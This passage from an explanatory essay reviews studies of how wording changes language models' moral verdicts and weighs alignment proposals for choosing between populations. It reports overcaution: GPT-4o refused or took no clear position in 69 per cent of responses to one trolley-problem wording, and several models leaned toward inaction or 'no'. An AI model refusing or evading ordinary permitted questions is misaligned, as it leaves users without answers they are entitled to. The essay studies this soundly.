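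Reasoning step by step more than halved the rate of double inaction but more than doubled the rate of double action. Models were less consistent when asked to imagine the other version than when they answered directly, so telling a model to consider a question from both sides may not remove framing effects.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and found that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", unlike the human participants. Cheung and colleagues note that the phrasing then influences the decision even when the physical action stays the same. If a model had this tendency in population ethics, it might say "no" both to "Is A better than Z?" and to "Is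 Z better than A?" A tester would need a third question to identify the bias, because someone who thinks the two are equally good or cannot be ranked would also say "no" twice.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave four OpenAI models several wordings of the trolley problem, with 100 requests for each. When the prompt named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99 per cent of the time. Those questions differ in substance, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But when the prompt kept "Should I" and described the case in full, the rate was 100 per cent. The description adds little information for a model already familiar with the trolley problem, so the change from 14 to 100 per cent is closer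 to a pure framing effect.

GPT-4o refused to answer or took no clear position in 69 per cent of its responses to the original wording. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had answered yes to the same prompt 30 per cent of the time. Himmelreich suspects that a change in OpenAI's safety filters caused the difference but cannot rule out other causes.

Language models' verdicts on everyday moral conflicts can depend heavily on how they are elicited. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 per cent that changed when the models were rerun on the same text. Retelling the story from another point of view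 altered 24.3 per cent. Changes to the elicitation procedure had the largest effects, for example asking for the explanation before the verdict or leaving out the instructions. Only 35.7 per cent of verdicts were the same under all three procedures tested.

Other tests also found that presentation affects models' moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotional wording reversed up to 20 per cent of yes-or-no moral judgements, with smaller effects on more capable models. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. But models differ greatly. *VAL-Bench* (2025), which measures whether a model expresses the same beliefs under opposed framings, found consistency ranging from about 10 to 80 per cent.

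Consistent wording would not be enough if a model's preferences were incoherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements about possible outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. As a statement becomes more desirable, a coherent model should choose it at least as often. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3 per cent of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. The standard is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. But the results show why researchers cannot conclude that a model has coherent values just because they can fit a utility function to its answers.

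The same design would suit population ethics. Researchers could raise everyone in Z from +1 to +2, then to +3, and check that a model never becomes less likely to choose Z over A. Searches have found neither such a test nor a study that gives models the same population choice in different wordings. *Story Imprinting* (2026) includes questions on population ethics and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future, but it classifies models' positions and does not vary the framing. The evidence about framing in language models therefore concerns other dilemmas, mostly tested on models released before 2026.

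### Four proposals

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. It would correct misunderstandings, such as the belief that a life at +1 is miserable. As with laundered preferences, though, the result may depend on which question someone considers first. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, adds that present preferences may not determine an answer. Our ancestors ten million years ago had no preferences about colonising space, and he thinks our preferences tell us similarly little about states of consciousness we cannot conceive of. But Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If they disagree about A and Z, his proposal does not rank them, much like Eckersley's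 partial order.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend dividing one's confidence among moral theories and, where the theories' values are comparable, choosing the option with the highest expected value. Suppose someone is 85 per cent confident in the total view and 15 per cent confident in a critical level of 5. If Z has 2 trillion people, Z is better by 1 trillion on the total view and A is better by 8.95 trillion on the critical-level view, so A has the higher expected value. Z has the higher expected value once it has more than about 4 trillion people. If confidence in the total view is 80 per cent or less, with the rest in the critical-level view, A has the higher expected value however many people Z has.

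The average view is harder to include because it measures value in points per person instead of total welfare. If one point of average welfare is treated as worth a trillion units of total welfare, someone with 99 per cent confidence in the average view and 1 per cent in the total view should still choose Z if it has more than about 9.8 quadrillion people. Any fixed exchange rate favours Z once its population is large enough, because adding people raises the stakes only on the total view. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest rescaling theories that have no common unit so that their values have equal variance, but the answer can then depend on which options the rescaling covers. A designer also needs a source for the confidence levels, and if they come from surveys, the wording can influence them too.

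In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors reject preferences as the basis of alignment and argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. An assistant might follow a norm of explaining the arguments about population size without promoting a ranking. People who disagree about A and Z could accept such a norm, so it does not require a stable judgement about the two populations. However, it may be of little help to a system that has to choose between policies, and the people whose existence is in question cannot join the negotiation. *Position* recommends an optional mode in language models that bases the objective on well-being instead of immediate preferences. A user's long-term well-being is a better guide to what is good for that user, but it does not determine whether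 there should be more people.

The most cautious proposal is to leave population verdicts out of the objective and have the system refer them to people. A designer could require this whenever the main axiologies disagree, but it is difficult to recognise such cases reliably. GPT-4o avoided a clear answer to the trolley problem in one wording and answered almost every time in another, so a system might refer a decision to people under one description and decide itself under an equivalent one. A rule based on the options themselves, such as whether they differ in how many people will exist, would be less vulnerable to changes in wording. However, it would apply to nearly every large policy, since housing, education and tax rules can all affect the number of births.

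Referring the choice to people also takes time, during which existing policies continue to affect who is born. The system still has to describe the options, and its wording could decide the result. A system trained to write descriptions that people approve of might settle on one wording without anyone having chosen it. Designers could require it to show both wordings and report when people's answers differ, which would at least let decision-makers see how much the result depends on the wording.
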